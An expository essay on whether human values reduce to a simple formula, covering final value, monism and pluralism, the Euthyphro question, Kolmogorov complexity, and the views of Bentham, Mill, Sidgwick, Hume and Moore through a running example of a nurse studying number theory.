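# Whether human values reduce to a simple formula, and where the valuing of life and joy comes from

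## Three questions about value and the terms they need

People value knowledge, art, friendship, life and joy. In ethics, philosophers ask which things are worth having, and in metaethics they ask what that worth is and where it comes from. Philosophers have asked both questions since Plato, though the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* dates the modern form of metaethics to the English philosopher G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* of 1903.

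Suppose a retired nurse has spent six years teaching herself number theory. She isn't studying for an exam or to impress an employer, and when a friend asks what the proofs are for, she says she wants to understand them. A philosopher could ask her about structure, meaning whether one short rule, such as "more pleasure is better", covers everything she values, including the proofs, her friends and her garden. A psychologist or a biologist would be more likely to ask about origin, meaning how she came to care about proofs. A third question, about grounding, is what makes understanding number theory worth anything, if it is worth anything.

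### Worth for its own sake

The nurse treats understanding as having *final value*, the worth a thing has for its own sake. Her textbook has *instrumental value*, the worth a thing has as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces the difference through a chain of questions, starting with why it is good to help people in need. Helping them is good because it is good that their needs be met, and that is perhaps good because it brings them pleasure. Each answer derives one thing's goodness from the goodness of another, so the chain has to end at something whose goodness does not derive from anything else.

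The American philosopher Monroe Beardsley rejected this, holding that all value is derivative. He argued that even if something had final value, nobody could know it, so it could play no role in reasoning about what to do. The entry replies that our ignorance would leave open whether anything has such value. That seems right, but it does not rescue the chain argument, which assumes without argument that a chain of goods cannot continue forever or form a circle.

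In 1983 Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher in the tradition of Kant, objected that philosophers who contrast "intrinsic" with instrumental value conflate two distinctions. One is between ends, which people value for their own sake, and means. The other is between things that have value in themselves and things that get it from another source. Shelly Kagan's example is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation, which may be good for its own sake but owes that value to its history. For this reason Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, use "intrinsic" for value that depends on a thing's internal properties and "final" for the value of ends. The nurse values number theory as an end, but this doesn't show whether its worth is independent of her, since a thing could have final value only because someone cares about it.

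Final value also differs from being good *for* someone. A villain's health is good for the villain, but one can accept this and still deny that his health is a good thing.

### One good or several

Suppose the nurse skips a lecture on prime numbers to sit with a sick friend. She is sure she chose correctly but still regrets missing the lecture. *Value monism* is the view that only one kind of thing has final value, while *value pluralism* is the view that several kinds do. The best-known form of monism is *hedonism*, the view that only pleasure or joy is good for its own sake and only pain is bad for its own sake.

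Her regret seems to support pluralism. Blum's (2023) *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism* reports that pluralists are usually thought to be better at explaining why valuable things are so unlike one another and why someone can reasonably regret a justified decision. If the visit and the lecture were both just quantities of pleasure, then she took the larger quantity and it is hard to see what she lost. But the same case also helps monists, who can explain how she managed to compare the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* describes a similar trade-off. Monists who have identified the "super value" to which all the others reduce have finished much of their work, but they risk missing the texture of ethical life. Pluralists keep that texture but must still explain how the separate values relate.

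### The Euthyphro question

The classic statement of the grounding question is in Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*. Euthyphro, a diviner who claims exact knowledge of piety, eventually defines the pious as what all the gods love. Socrates then asks whether the gods love it because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it.

Socrates argues from the direction of explanation. A thing is in the state of being carried because someone carries it, not the other way around. Likewise, a thing is dear to the gods because they love it. But Euthyphro has agreed that the gods love the pious *because it is pious*. Their love therefore explains why a thing is dear to them but not why it is pious, so being pious and being dear to the gods can't be the same. Socrates concludes that Euthyphro has named an attribute of piety rather than its essence. Even if the gods loved all pious things and nothing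 else, that wouldn't show which fact explains the other.

The refutation works only because Euthyphro made that concession. Someone who insists that things are pious because the gods love them escapes it. The modern debate about value is largely between people who make the same concession about human beings, that we value things because they are valuable, and people who refuse it and say that things are valuable because we value them.

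The first answer is *realism about value*. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) defines it as the view that at least some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, which include desires and feelings of approval as well as considered judgements. On this view, we discover values. The word "all" matters because an opponent of realism can also say that the nurse is wrong about what is valuable, as long as the standard she falls short of comes from her other attitudes.

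*Constructivism*, a developed form of the second answer, holds that truths about value are fixed by what follows from the standpoint of beings who already value things. Greif (2025), in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism*, retells an example from Street, a constructivist, about two simple organisms. One values only survival and the other values only its own death. Each comes upon a poisonous plant without knowing that it is poisonous. On the constructivist view, the first has a reason not to eat the plant and the second has a reason to eat it, whether or not they realise it. Neither is mistaken in its basic value, because nothing outside the organism sets a standard for that. A realist will find this hard to accept about the second organism. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) note that some philosophers count constructivism as a kind of realism, but here the two terms name opposed answers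 to the Euthyphro question.

### Why one answer leaves the others open

Views about the structure of value and views about its grounding can be combined freely. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian moral philosopher, was a hedonist who thought reason can discover that pleasure is good. Thomas Hobbes held in the seventeenth century that a thing's goodness consists in someone's desire for it. If people ultimately desire only pleasure, his view also makes pleasure the only good, and the reason is that people want it. Moore and W. D. Ross, a fellow realist, thought that several different things are good whether or not anyone wants them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, also thinks that many things matter, but he ties their value to *idealised preference*. A *preference* is a person's ranking of one outcome above another, and an idealised preference is the ranking that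 person would have if fully informed and thinking clearly.

| Position | What has final value | What makes it good | What follows for the nurse's number theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple and discovered (Sidgwick) | Pleasure alone | The nature of pleasure, whatever anyone wants | It is worth the pleasure it brings to her and others |
| Simple and dependent on desire | Pleasure alone, since people ultimately want nothing else | People's wanting it | It is worth the same pleasure, but only because people want pleasure |
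| Plural and discovered (Moore, Ross) | Several things, such as knowledge or the enjoyment of beauty | The nature of those things, whatever anyone wants | Her understanding can add worth beyond the pleasure she takes in it |
| Plural and dependent on preference (Yudkowsky) | Many things | Idealised preference | Her understanding counts if people would still want such a thing with full information and a clear head |

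The top row treats the value of pleasure as independent of minds, even though pleasure is a state of mind, because the table sorts theories by what makes a thing good. Sidgwick's pleasure exists only in minds, but on his view it is good whether or not anyone approves of it. Korsgaard, in *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, instead sorts theories by what the good thing is. She groups hedonism with desire theories as forms of "subjectivism", because both identify good ends by reference to a psychological state.

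The history of philosophy partly supports this independence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists George Berkeley, John Stuart Mill, Moore and R. M. Hare as all accepting some form of utilitarianism, the theory that right action brings about the most good, while holding radically different views in metaethics. The example is a little loose, since Moore's utilitarianism counted more goods than pleasure. The entry also cites Stephen Darwall's remark that certain views tend to go together. Philosophers who identify moral facts with natural facts, for example, have almost always been utilitarians. So a person's answer about grounding may help predict their answer about structure, but it doesn't entail it.

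The origin of a value is a separate question, because a cause is not a justification. Perhaps the nurse loves proofs because a teacher once praised her, or because natural selection favoured curious primates. Either explanation could be true in any row of the table. Similarly, she believes that seven eights are fifty-six because someone drilled it into her, but that fact by itself does not show whether the belief is correct.

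The causal story behind a belief can still count as evidence about whether to trust it when combined with another premise. Suppose a student believes an answer because her teacher drilled it into her. If the teacher would have drilled in the same answer whether or not it was right, the drilling gives her no reason to trust it. Street argues that if realism about value is true, natural selection would similarly have shaped our values whether or not they were right. Her argument depends on this premise, which people can dispute while agreeing on every biological fact.

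### What counts as a simple formula

"Simple" has been loose so far, and it can be made exact. Suppose there are a million possible outcomes, numbered from 0 to 999,999, and outcome *n* contains *n* minutes of pleasure and nothing else of interest. A hedonist's ranking of them, best first, takes one line in the programming language Python:

`sorted(range(1000000), reverse=True)`

That is 36 characters, or 288 bits at eight bits a character. If someone instead ranks the same outcomes in an order with no pattern, the only way to communicate the ranking is to write out the full table. A million outcomes can be ranked in 1,000,000! different orders (a million times 999,999 times 999,998, and so on down to one), so specifying one of them takes about 18.5 million bits.

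*Kolmogorov complexity*, after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, who defined it in 1965, measures this difference. It is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object, here a ranking of outcomes. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, write it as

$$C_U(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}$$

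where *x* is the ranking written as a string of bits, *U* is the programming language, *p* is any program that outputs *x* in that language, and |*p*| is the program's length in bits.

Kolmogorov showed that the choice of language matters only up to a constant, even though a line of Python might take a page in a clumsier language. Some languages are *optimal*, meaning that for such a language *U* and any other language *V* there is a number *c* such that C_U(x) ≤ C_V(x) + *c* for every *x*. Ray Solomonoff, who had published essentially the same result in 1964, explained intuitively that one can put a fixed set of translation instructions in front of any program written for *V* and run the combined program in *U*. The constant is the length of those instructions, and it stays the same however long the ranking is.

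The difference between two languages' measures of complexity need not be small. A designer could build the patternless table into a language as a single symbol, and the table would then look simple in that language. Kolmogorov, whom Bauwens and colleagues quote, made the educated guess that "reasonable" languages would probably differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so that the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is well defined for practical purposes. A gap of hundreds of bits is about as long as the hedonist's whole program, so the measure cannot separate a theory with one good from a theory with four goods and a short rule for weighing them, though it can separate either from an 18-million-bit table.

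Pluralism is therefore different from complexity, and a monist theory can still be complex. The Python line was short because the example supplied the minutes of pleasure, but real outcomes don't come with such labels. Similarly, "Maximise pleasure" is a short sentence in English partly because English speakers already know what pleasure is. The relevant measure is *conditional* complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the ranking when given some other data as input. The hedonist's ranking has a tiny conditional complexity if the input is a column of pleasure totals. If the input is only a physical description of each world, the program must also specify which arrangements of matter amount to pleasure and how much, and nobody knows how long that part would be.

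The measure also gives the two sides unequal burdens of proof. One could in principle prove that human values are simple by writing a short program and checking its ranking against what people value. There is no matching way to prove that they are complex. Bauwens and colleagues note that no program computes Kolmogorov complexity, and that any computable method of certifying that objects are complex fails above some fixed level. Centuries of failure to find a formula may be good evidence that none exists, but they don't prove it. Counting programs doesn't settle the question either. There are so few short programs that fewer than one in a million of the possible orders has a program even 20 bits shorter than the full table, but this would settle the question only if people's values were a random draw from the possible orders, which they obviously are not.

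A *utility function* is a rule that gives each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. A person who has one doesn't necessarily have simple values, even though a single quantity sums up everything they care about. The patternless ranking also has a utility function, which gives the worst outcome 1, the next worst 2, and so on up to a million. Writing that function down takes the full table. From 1926 onwards, economists and mathematicians have proved theorems about when a person's preferences are consistent enough to have a utility function, but these theorems put no limit on how long the function is.

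## Happiness as the single measure, and Hume on feeling, 1725 to 1907

In 1725 the Scottish philosopher Francis Hutcheson tried to put moral worth into equations in *An inquiry into the original of our ideas of beauty and virtue*, whose title page advertised "an Attempt to introduce a Mathematical Calculation in Subjects of Morality". He thought that people comparing actions judge virtue in proportion to the happiness they expect from an action and the number of people who will enjoy it. He concluded that the best action is the one that "procures the greatest Happiness for the greatest Numbers". He added that the "Dignity, or moral Importance" of some people could make up for a smaller number of them, but didn't say how to weigh dignity against numbers.

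Hutcheson used algebra to measure how good a person is. He wrote M = B × A, where M is the public good the person produces, B is their benevolence and A is their ability, so benevolence is M divided by A. If the retired nurse has 5 units of ability and does 3 units of good, she scores 0.6, while a millionaire who has 100 units of ability and does 20 units of good scores 0.2. Hutcheson also corrected for self-interest. If the nurse acted partly for a reward worth 1 unit, he subtracts it from the good she did, and her score falls to 0.4. If she gave up an advantage worth 1 unit to help, he adds it, and her score rises to 0.8. The highest possible score is 1, which goes to anyone who does all the good in their power. Hutcheson thought this explained the Stoics' boast that a human being could equal the gods in virtue.

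He removed the algebra from the fourth edition because it "appear'd useless, and were disagreeable to some Readers". Calling it useless seems fair, because M and A can only be found by judging them, and someone who can already judge how much good a person did, and how much she could have done, learns little from the division. He also counted virtue itself as the chief part of happiness, so his "happiness" was not a plain sum of pleasant feelings.

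### Bentham's sum

Jeremy Bentham, the English legal reformer, applied the arithmetic to the feelings that an act produces. His *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) lists four circumstances that determine how great a pleasure or pain is for the person who feels it: intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. Judging the act that causes the feeling requires two more. *Fecundity* is the chance that a pleasure leads to more pleasures, or a pain to more pains, and *purity* is the chance that a pleasure does not lead to pains, or a pain to pleasures. The seventh, *extent*, is the number of people the act affects.

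Bentham's procedure starts with one person affected by an act. It adds up the pleasures the act produces at first and subtracts the pains, then does the same for the pleasures and pains that follow. It repeats this for everyone whose interests are involved and adds the results.

Suppose the nurse is choosing between an evening of number theory and an evening of drinking with two friends. Bentham gives no rule for combining intensity, duration and certainty into one value, but the obvious one is to multiply them. In the table below, an intensity of 1 means a faint pleasure or pain.

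| Evening | What she feels | Intensity | Hours | Chance | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Pleasure of working on proofs | 2 | 3 | 1 | +6 |
| Study | Frustration when she is stuck | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Study | Satisfaction over the next month | 3 | 4 | 0.5 | +6 |
| Drinking | Pleasure of the evening | 5 | 3 | 1 | +15 |
| Drinking | Hangover | 3 | 5 | 0.6 | −9 |
| Drinking | Happy memories over the next month | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | +2 |

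For the nurse alone, studying scores 11 and drinking 8. Her satisfaction over the next month counts under the fecundity of studying, and the hangover under the impurity of drinking. Including extent reverses the result, because drinking rises to 12 if each friend gets 2 units of pleasure from her company. But if the pleasure of drinking has an intensity of 4 rather than 5, drinking falls to 9 and studying again scores higher.

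Some of these inputs can be measured. The nurse could time the evening, count the people affected (the extent), and use a diary of past evenings to estimate the 60% chance of a hangover. But the intensities are guesses. The intensity of 5 for drinking reflects only the nurse's impression that drinking is more than twice as enjoyable per hour as proofs, and that one guess decides the result.

The weights in the table are choices, because no fact about the nurse's evening determines them. Under these weights, an hour at intensity 4 is worth four hours at intensity 1, a unit of pain cancels a unit of pleasure, and a friend's unit counts as much as hers. Bentham's instruction to add everything up requires weights of this kind but doesn't justify them. He also holds that nearer pleasures are worth more, but doesn't say how much more, and the table leaves nearness out. If the nurse halved the value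 of everything spread over the next month, studying would fall from 11 to 8 and drinking, with the friends included, from 12 to 11.

Bentham thought people should keep the procedure in view, though he did not expect them to work through all of it before every moral judgement. He also thought they already reason this way when their interests are clear to them. His example is the price of land, which rises with the length, certainty and nearness of the buyer's possession. But he concedes that the intensity of the pleasures the land will bring "is never thought of", because it depends on what each owner does with it. So his best evidence covers the quantities that can be tracked with clocks and records, but not intensity, which settled the nurse's evening.

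Bentham's rule, like the one-line program for ranking outcomes, is short only if someone else has already supplied the numbers, in this case the intensity of each pleasure and pain.

### Edgeworth's unit

In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed a unit for the intensity of pleasure, the "just perceivable increment". He borrowed the idea from experimental psychologists of his day, who studied sensation through the smallest change a person can notice. If someone could notice ten separate steps between feeling indifferent and feeling as she does over a good proof, the proof gives her ten units of intensity. The total pleasure of a group then has three dimensions: intensity, time and the number of people.

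To show what a complete measurement would be, Edgeworth imagined a "psychophysical machine", the hedonimeter, with a needle that follows a person's pleasure from moment to moment and traces it on a moving plate. The person's happiness between two times is the area under the curve. In modern notation,

$$H = \int_{t_1}^{t_2} p(t)\,dt$$

where *p*(*t*) is the height of the pleasure at time *t*.

Nobody had such a machine, but the unit of measurement posed a deeper difficulty. Edgeworth needed every just-noticeable step in pleasure to be the same size, and he called this "a first principle incapable of proof". He compared it to the rule in probability theory that treats cases as equally likely when nothing distinguishes them. If the nurse can notice twenty steps between indifference and her greatest pleasure, and her friend only ten, then by Edgeworth's count the nurse's greatest pleasure is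 twice her friend's. But if the friend's steps are twice as large, their greatest pleasures are equal. Testing what each woman can notice would not show whether this is so, because it counts the steps without measuring their size.

Edgeworth compared sharing out the means of happiness to sharing out fuel among engines of different efficiency, and concluded that the greatest total happiness does not always require equal shares. People with a greater capacity for pleasure may have a claim to more. That claim rests partly on convention if the size of the steps is a convention.

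Edgeworth admitted that intensity was the hard part to measure. Clocks can measure time and a census can count people, he wrote, but the atoms of pleasure "are not easy to distinguish". He argued that we can at least see that there is more happiness here and less there, "and that is enough", since mathematicians often reason about greater and less without having any numbers. That is sometimes enough, but it doesn't settle the nurse's choice, where studying is better for her and drinking is better for her friends, so the answer depends on how much better. In his review of *Mathematical Psychics* from the same year, William Stanley Jevons described Edgeworth, more or less accurately, as using the methods of physics "to illustrate, if not solve" the problems of a science of pleasure.

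### Mill's competent judges

Bentham's seven circumstances for measuring pleasure don't include what kind of pleasure it is, so an hour of doing proofs and an hour of drinking beer are measured in the same way. Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), thought this absurd, because people consider quality as well as quantity when they estimate anything else.

Under Mill's test for quality, the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer, leaving aside any feeling that they morally ought to prefer it. If they would choose it even knowing that it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for any quantity of the other, Mill held that it is superior in quality, by so much that quantity hardly matters. He called it an unquestionable fact that people who know both kinds of pleasure prefer the way of life that uses their higher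 faculties. He thought few of them would agree to become an animal in return for all the pleasures an animal can have. He also wrote that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, and that if the fool disagrees, it is because he knows only his own side of the question.

Mill offered no survey to support this claim, and his treatment of contrary cases makes it hard to test. When someone who can enjoy poetry chooses gin, Mill blames temptation or weakness of character. Without an independent sign of weakness, he could disqualify any judge whose preference contradicts his claim. It is also unclear whether Socrates ever knew what it is like to be a satisfied fool.

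Gibbs (1986) notes in *Higher and Lower Pleasures* that for Mill the judges are the only measure of a pleasure's quantity as well as its quality. This makes it hard to see what their preference reveals. Suppose they all prefer the nurse's proofs to her evening of drinking. If the proofs are more pleasant, quality reduces to quantity, and Bentham could explain the preference by rating their pleasure as more intense. If the proofs are less pleasant but still better, something besides pleasantness makes them better, such as the use of her intelligence, and accepting this means giving up hedonism as Bentham understood it.

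A defender of Mill can answer that only pleasures are good for their own sake on his view, while the value of each pleasure depends on its kind as well as its amount. This is consistent and keeps Mill a monist about final value, but he no longer has a single measure. The rule now needs a list of the kinds of pleasure and a ranking of them. If Mill meant "any quantity" literally, we compare the higher pleasures first and consider the lower ones only to break a tie. A life with one extra minute of number theory would then rank above a life with fifty extra years of good dinners, and it is hard to believe that competent judges would choose that way.

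The Euthyphro question also applies to the judges in Mill's test. They might prefer number theory because it is the better pleasure, or their preference might be what makes it better. The test works equally well either way, so it doesn't settle which is true.

### Sidgwick on knowledge, beauty and virtue

Henry Sidgwick returned to measuring pleasure by quantity alone, and gave perhaps the most careful defence of pleasure as the only final good. His *Methods of Ethics* reached its seventh edition in 1907, after his death. By "pleasure" he means any feeling that is desirable considered merely as a feeling, which includes quiet absorption in a proof as well as coarser pleasures. He also treats the person who has the feeling, at the time she has it, as the final authority on how desirable it is. On this account Mill's separate scale of quality is unnecessary, but the intensity score is itself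 a judgement of worth, so a hedonimeter would have to record how desirable each feeling seems to the person feeling it.

The nurse's remaining conviction is that understanding is worth having for its own sake. Sidgwick separates three things in the experience of knowing: the bare thought, the feeling that comes with it, and the relation between the mind and the facts that makes the thought true. He calls the bare thought "quite neutral in respect of desirability". Valuing knowledge for the feeling is hedonism, so anyone who thinks knowledge has a further value of its own must be thinking of the relation.

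Some people seem to want the relation itself. Sidgwick describes a man who prefers knowing a painful truth to half-believing a comfortable fiction, regardless of any later effects. If this man learned that his "truth" was false, he would think he had chosen wrongly. But his past feelings would be unchanged, so they cannot have been what he was choosing. The same holds for someone who chooses freedom and poverty over luxurious servitude, and later becomes convinced that freedom is an illusion.

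Sidgwick's argument so far supports his opponents, because it shows that people care about more than their own states of mind. He then asks what people can justify on reflection. He argues that when we "sit down in a cool hour", a phrase he borrows from Bishop Butler, we can defend the importance of truth or freedom only by showing that it contributes to the happiness of sentient beings. He does not derive this from anything more basic. He asks readers to judge it for themselves, and admits that several cultivated people have done so and disagreed.

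His treatment of beauty is similar. Sidgwick finds nothing good "out of relation to human existence, or at least to some consciousness or feeling", and thinks nobody would find it rational to produce beauty in nature that no one could ever contemplate. Many people would agree, but this shows at most that beauty needs an observer to be good, not that pleasure is the valuable part of observing it. Moore attacked Sidgwick on both points in 1903.

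Sidgwick's other evidence is common opinion. He says people praise the "ideal" goods roughly in proportion to the pleasure they produce. People are most impressed by knowledge once it has proved fruitful. They tolerate research with no obvious use because such research has often turned out to be useful, and because curiosity is an innocent pleasure. When a branch of science becomes controversial, as experiments on live animals had in his day, both sides argue mainly about benefits and suffering. Once people accept that zeal for virtue can turn into fanaticism and make everyone more miserable, they will generally judge how far to cultivate virtue by its effect on happiness.

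The proportion between praise and pleasure is only rough, and a pluralist would expect it too. If knowledge and beauty were good in themselves, people who recognised this would usually enjoy them, so praise and pleasure would still rise together. Only cases in which the two diverge can distinguish the theories, so later critics of hedonism invented some. The most famous is a machine that gives its user perfect but false experiences.

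Sidgwick ends by challenging anyone who rejects happiness as the common measure to find another way to compare truth with beauty, and both with the pain that pursuing them may cause. He reports that he had "failed to find" a systematic one. This is a problem for pluralism, but needing a common measure is not evidence that one exists. His own measure also depends on comparisons of intensity that nobody had learned to make.

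### Why aiming at pleasure can fail

People who pursue things other than pleasure for their own sake often end up happier. This is the paradox of hedonism, and Sidgwick's explanation of it also defends his theory that pleasure is the only final good. He points out that many pleasures are available only to someone who wants something other than pleasure. A person who helps a friend only to enjoy the warm feeling of helping won't get that feeling, because it depends on caring about the friend. People also act more effectively when they concentrate on a limited goal, and a full and happy life seems to require interests outside oneself.

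If the nurse treated number theory as a source of pleasure and checked her enjoyment every few minutes, she would give up at the first difficult lemma and miss the satisfaction of finishing the proof. She gets that pleasure because she wants to know whether the theorem is true. A hedonist should therefore advise her to keep wanting to know, and Sidgwick concludes that pursuing truth, beauty and virtue for their own sakes is "indirectly and secondarily" rational. Happiness remains the standard for deciding how much of her life to give to number theory.

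This answers the complaint that hedonism can't account for people like her. It also makes her attitude weak evidence about whether knowledge has final value, since hedonists and pluralists both expect flourishing people to value it for its own sake.

### Hume on where reasons stop

Sidgwick believed that reason showed him that other people's happiness is as desirable as his own. A century earlier, David Hume had denied that reason could give anyone an ultimate end. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his 1751 *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy, because sickness is painful. If you then ask why he hates pain, "it is impossible he can ever give any" reason. He might also say that he needs his health for his work, his work for money, and money for pleasure, but he can give no further reason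 for wanting pleasure. Hume concludes that something must be desirable on its own account, because of its "immediate accord or agreement with human sentiment and affection".

Hume's argument is stronger than the earlier one about chains of goods because it concerns the reasons a person can give, and nobody has infinitely many. The man could still give circular reasons, exercising so that he can work and working so that he can afford to exercise, but someone with no other reason for either would be hard to understand.

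Hume is not a hedonist about ends, though he can look like one because the questions happen to end in pleasure and pain. He says in the same passage that virtue is also desirable on its own account, "without fee and reward". On his view, the number of final ends depends on what people turn out to care about, and nothing guarantees that a short rule covers it. He treats this as a question for observation, to be answered by collecting the qualities that people approve of and seeing what they have in common. He thought a large part of the answer was usefulness to human happiness.

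To show that approval comes from feeling, Hume asks where the wrongness of a crime is. In a case of ingratitude, we can establish by reason that one person was kind and the other responded with indifference or ill will. The wrongness can't be the contrast between them, because the same contrast exists when someone returns good for evil, which is admirable. Hume also argues that a young tree that overtops and kills its parent stands in the same relation to it as the emperor Nero did to the mother he murdered, yet nobody blames the tree. This example is less convincing, because a rationalist can reply that Nero knew what he was doing and intended it, so the relations differ. Hume's reply is that the knowledge and intention are only more facts, and we find no wrongness until someone feels something about them.

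Hume says the same of beauty. Euclid explained every property of the circle but never mentioned its beauty, because beauty is an effect the circle has on a certain kind of mind. Reason discovers objects as they are, while taste colours them with feeling, "gilding or staining" them, and so "raises, in a manner, a new creation". On this view, the nurse's delight adds something to number theory that none of the theorems contain. This view also explains why valuing something tends to move people to act, since for Hume reason alone is "no motive to action".

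### Error and disagreement

Hume thought that value comes from feeling, but also that people can be wrong about it. Millican, in *Hume's Ethics* (2023), warns against reading him as a moral sceptic because of his famous remark that reason is the slave of the passions. Hume gives reason the job of establishing the facts, so a feeling that rests on a factual mistake can be corrected. Oedipus, for example, made a mistake of fact when he killed a man without knowing that the man was his father. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* adds a second check: the feelings that reveal good and evil are those we have from an imaginatively sensitive and unbiased point of view, which excludes a thief's satisfaction with a successful robbery.

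Taste was a harder case for Hume. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), he sets out the view that "all sentiment is right", since a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, but he points out that anyone who ranked the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton would seem as absurd as someone who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife. For Hume, the standard of taste is the joint verdict of good judges, who have delicate perception, practice, experience of comparing works, freedom from prejudice and good sense, much as the standard for colour is how things look to a healthy eye in daylight.

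Hume illustrates delicate perception with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a barrel of wine, and both say it is good, except that one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. The key proves that both men detected something real, but not that a trace of leather makes wine worse. Someone could taste the leather just as clearly and like it, and Hume would then need a reason to call that person's palate defective.

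Hume's standard depends on how far good judges agree. He says we can derive an idea of perfect beauty if people whose faculties are sound have an entire or considerable uniformity of feeling. This condition may hold for Homer, whom readers admired in ancient Athens and Rome and still admired in Paris and London in Hume's time. Where sound judges differ, there is no joint verdict, and nothing else in his theory can settle which of them is right.

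Hume's more troubling case is Nero, who, Hume says, knew every relevant fact when he killed his mother but had become hardened against feelings that the rest of us have. We can call that a defect by the standard of human nature, but Hume traces that standard to "the internal frame and constitution of animals". So a creature with a different constitution could know everything we know and feel no horror at the murder, without being mistaken.

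## Knowledge, beauty and friendship as separate goods, from 1903

Moore had attended Sidgwick's lectures at Cambridge, and in much of *Principia Ethica* (1903) he tried to show that Sidgwick was wrong about pleasure. He agreed that the question comes down to what people judge on reflection, but thought Sidgwick had put it unfairly. Sidgwick had asked what the thought and its relation to the facts are worth without the feeling, but never what the feeling is worth without them.

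### Moore's isolation test

Moore wanted to apply the same test to everything that might be good in itself. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of his book, he tells readers to imagine a thing existing "in absolute isolation" and ask whether its existence would be good. The test excludes instrumental value. Medicine, for example, would be worth nothing in a universe without patients. Moore thought that freedom also has no value of its own, though it may be necessary for anything very good.

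The test also excludes any value that a thing owes to its history. Alone in an empty universe, Lincoln's pen would be no different from any other pen. It could therefore fail Moore's test and still have final value, meaning value for its own sake, because of its history. Hurka (2014), in *Value theory*, calls the view behind the test strict because it lets a state's intrinsic goodness depend only on properties that don't involve relations to other states.

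To test how good pleasure is on its own, Moore imagines someone who is conscious of pleasure and nothing else, not even of being conscious. He says nobody could think this very desirable, however much pleasure there was. He also quotes Plato's *Philebus*, where Socrates persuades Protarchus that a life of the greatest pleasures without memory, knowledge or true opinion would be the life of an oyster. Sidgwick could answer that readers recoil because they imagine being bored, which someone living that life would not be. It is hard to say who is right, since nobody remembers feeling pleasure and nothing else.

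Moore most famously uses the test against Sidgwick's claim that nobody would think it rational to produce beauty that no one could ever contemplate. In *Hedonism*, his third chapter, he describes two worlds that no human being ever has seen or could see. One has mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and the other is "simply one heap of filth". Moore still thinks it better for the beautiful one to exist, and that we would have a duty to produce it if we could do nothing better.

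If he is right, hedonism is false, because something nobody experiences can have value. But readers have to imagine the two worlds to compare them, and those who prefer the beautiful one may only be reacting to the picture in their heads. Later in the same book, Moore says that the value of unseen beauty is negligible compared with that of being conscious of beauty. By his *Ethics* (1912), he thought that nothing could be good in itself without containing some feeling.

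### Why the parts don't add up

Moore's stronger argument concerns his *principle of organic unities*, that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. In his opening chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, he says that a beautiful object has little value if nobody is conscious of it. Mere consciousness can't be worth much either, since being conscious of something dull is worth very little. But being conscious of a beautiful object is worth a great deal. If the object and the consciousness are each worth 1, the whole might be worth 50 instead of 2.

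A hedonist can answer that this sum leaves out a part, the pleasure of looking, which supplies the missing 48. Moore's discussion of emotion makes that answer harder to give. He thinks that admiration has little or no value by itself, that it greatly improves a state of mind when its object is beautiful, and that it often makes the state positively bad when its object is ugly. With invented numbers, the value of looking at a picture might be:

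| | Looking without feeling | Looking with admiration |
|---|---|---|
| Beautiful picture | 2 | 50 |
| Ugly picture | 0 | −20 |

Admiration adds 48 in the top row and subtracts 20 in the bottom row. If values simply added up, it would change both rows by the same amount. Counting the pleasure separately doesn't explain the difference, because the two admirers might be equally pleased.

The hedonist therefore has to reject the −20 and say that delight in an ugly picture is as good as equal delight in a beautiful one, apart from its effects. Many people would accept that about pictures, but it is much harder to accept if the ugly thing is someone's suffering. A hedonist must say that an assault is slightly less bad overall if a bystander enjoys watching it, provided the enjoyment has no further effects.

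Moore insisted that a part has exactly the same value in every whole, so the admiration in the table is worth the same in both rows and only the wholes differ in value. Philosophers who use the looser notion of intrinsic goodness that Hurka describes can say instead that the admiration itself is good in one row and bad in the other. Both methods give the same totals, and under both, you can't find the value of a whole by giving each part a fixed value and adding those values up.

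Heathwood (2013), in *Organic Unities*, applies the principle beyond single experiences to a whole life, which on the simplest view is worth the sum of its days. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* casts doubt on the principle.

Organic unities make a simple formula less likely but don't rule one out. If ten features of a situation matter and their values add, ten numbers are enough, but if each combination needs its own value, it takes 1,023. Those values may still follow a short rule, such as "multiply the strength of the admiration by the merit of its object", which would make admiration good in the top row and bad in the bottom one.

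Moore wrote that any whole containing all the great goods "must be of vast complexity", but this describes the best state of affairs rather than the rule for ranking states of affairs. He also thought that goodness is simple. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* explains that he meant nobody can analyse it into anything else. Goodness could be simple in this sense even if the list of good things were very long.

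### True belief and real friends

Moore thought the greatest goods by far were personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty. He thought knowledge added value as a part of other goods, rather than as a third good beside them, because admiring something you believe to be real is better if you are right.

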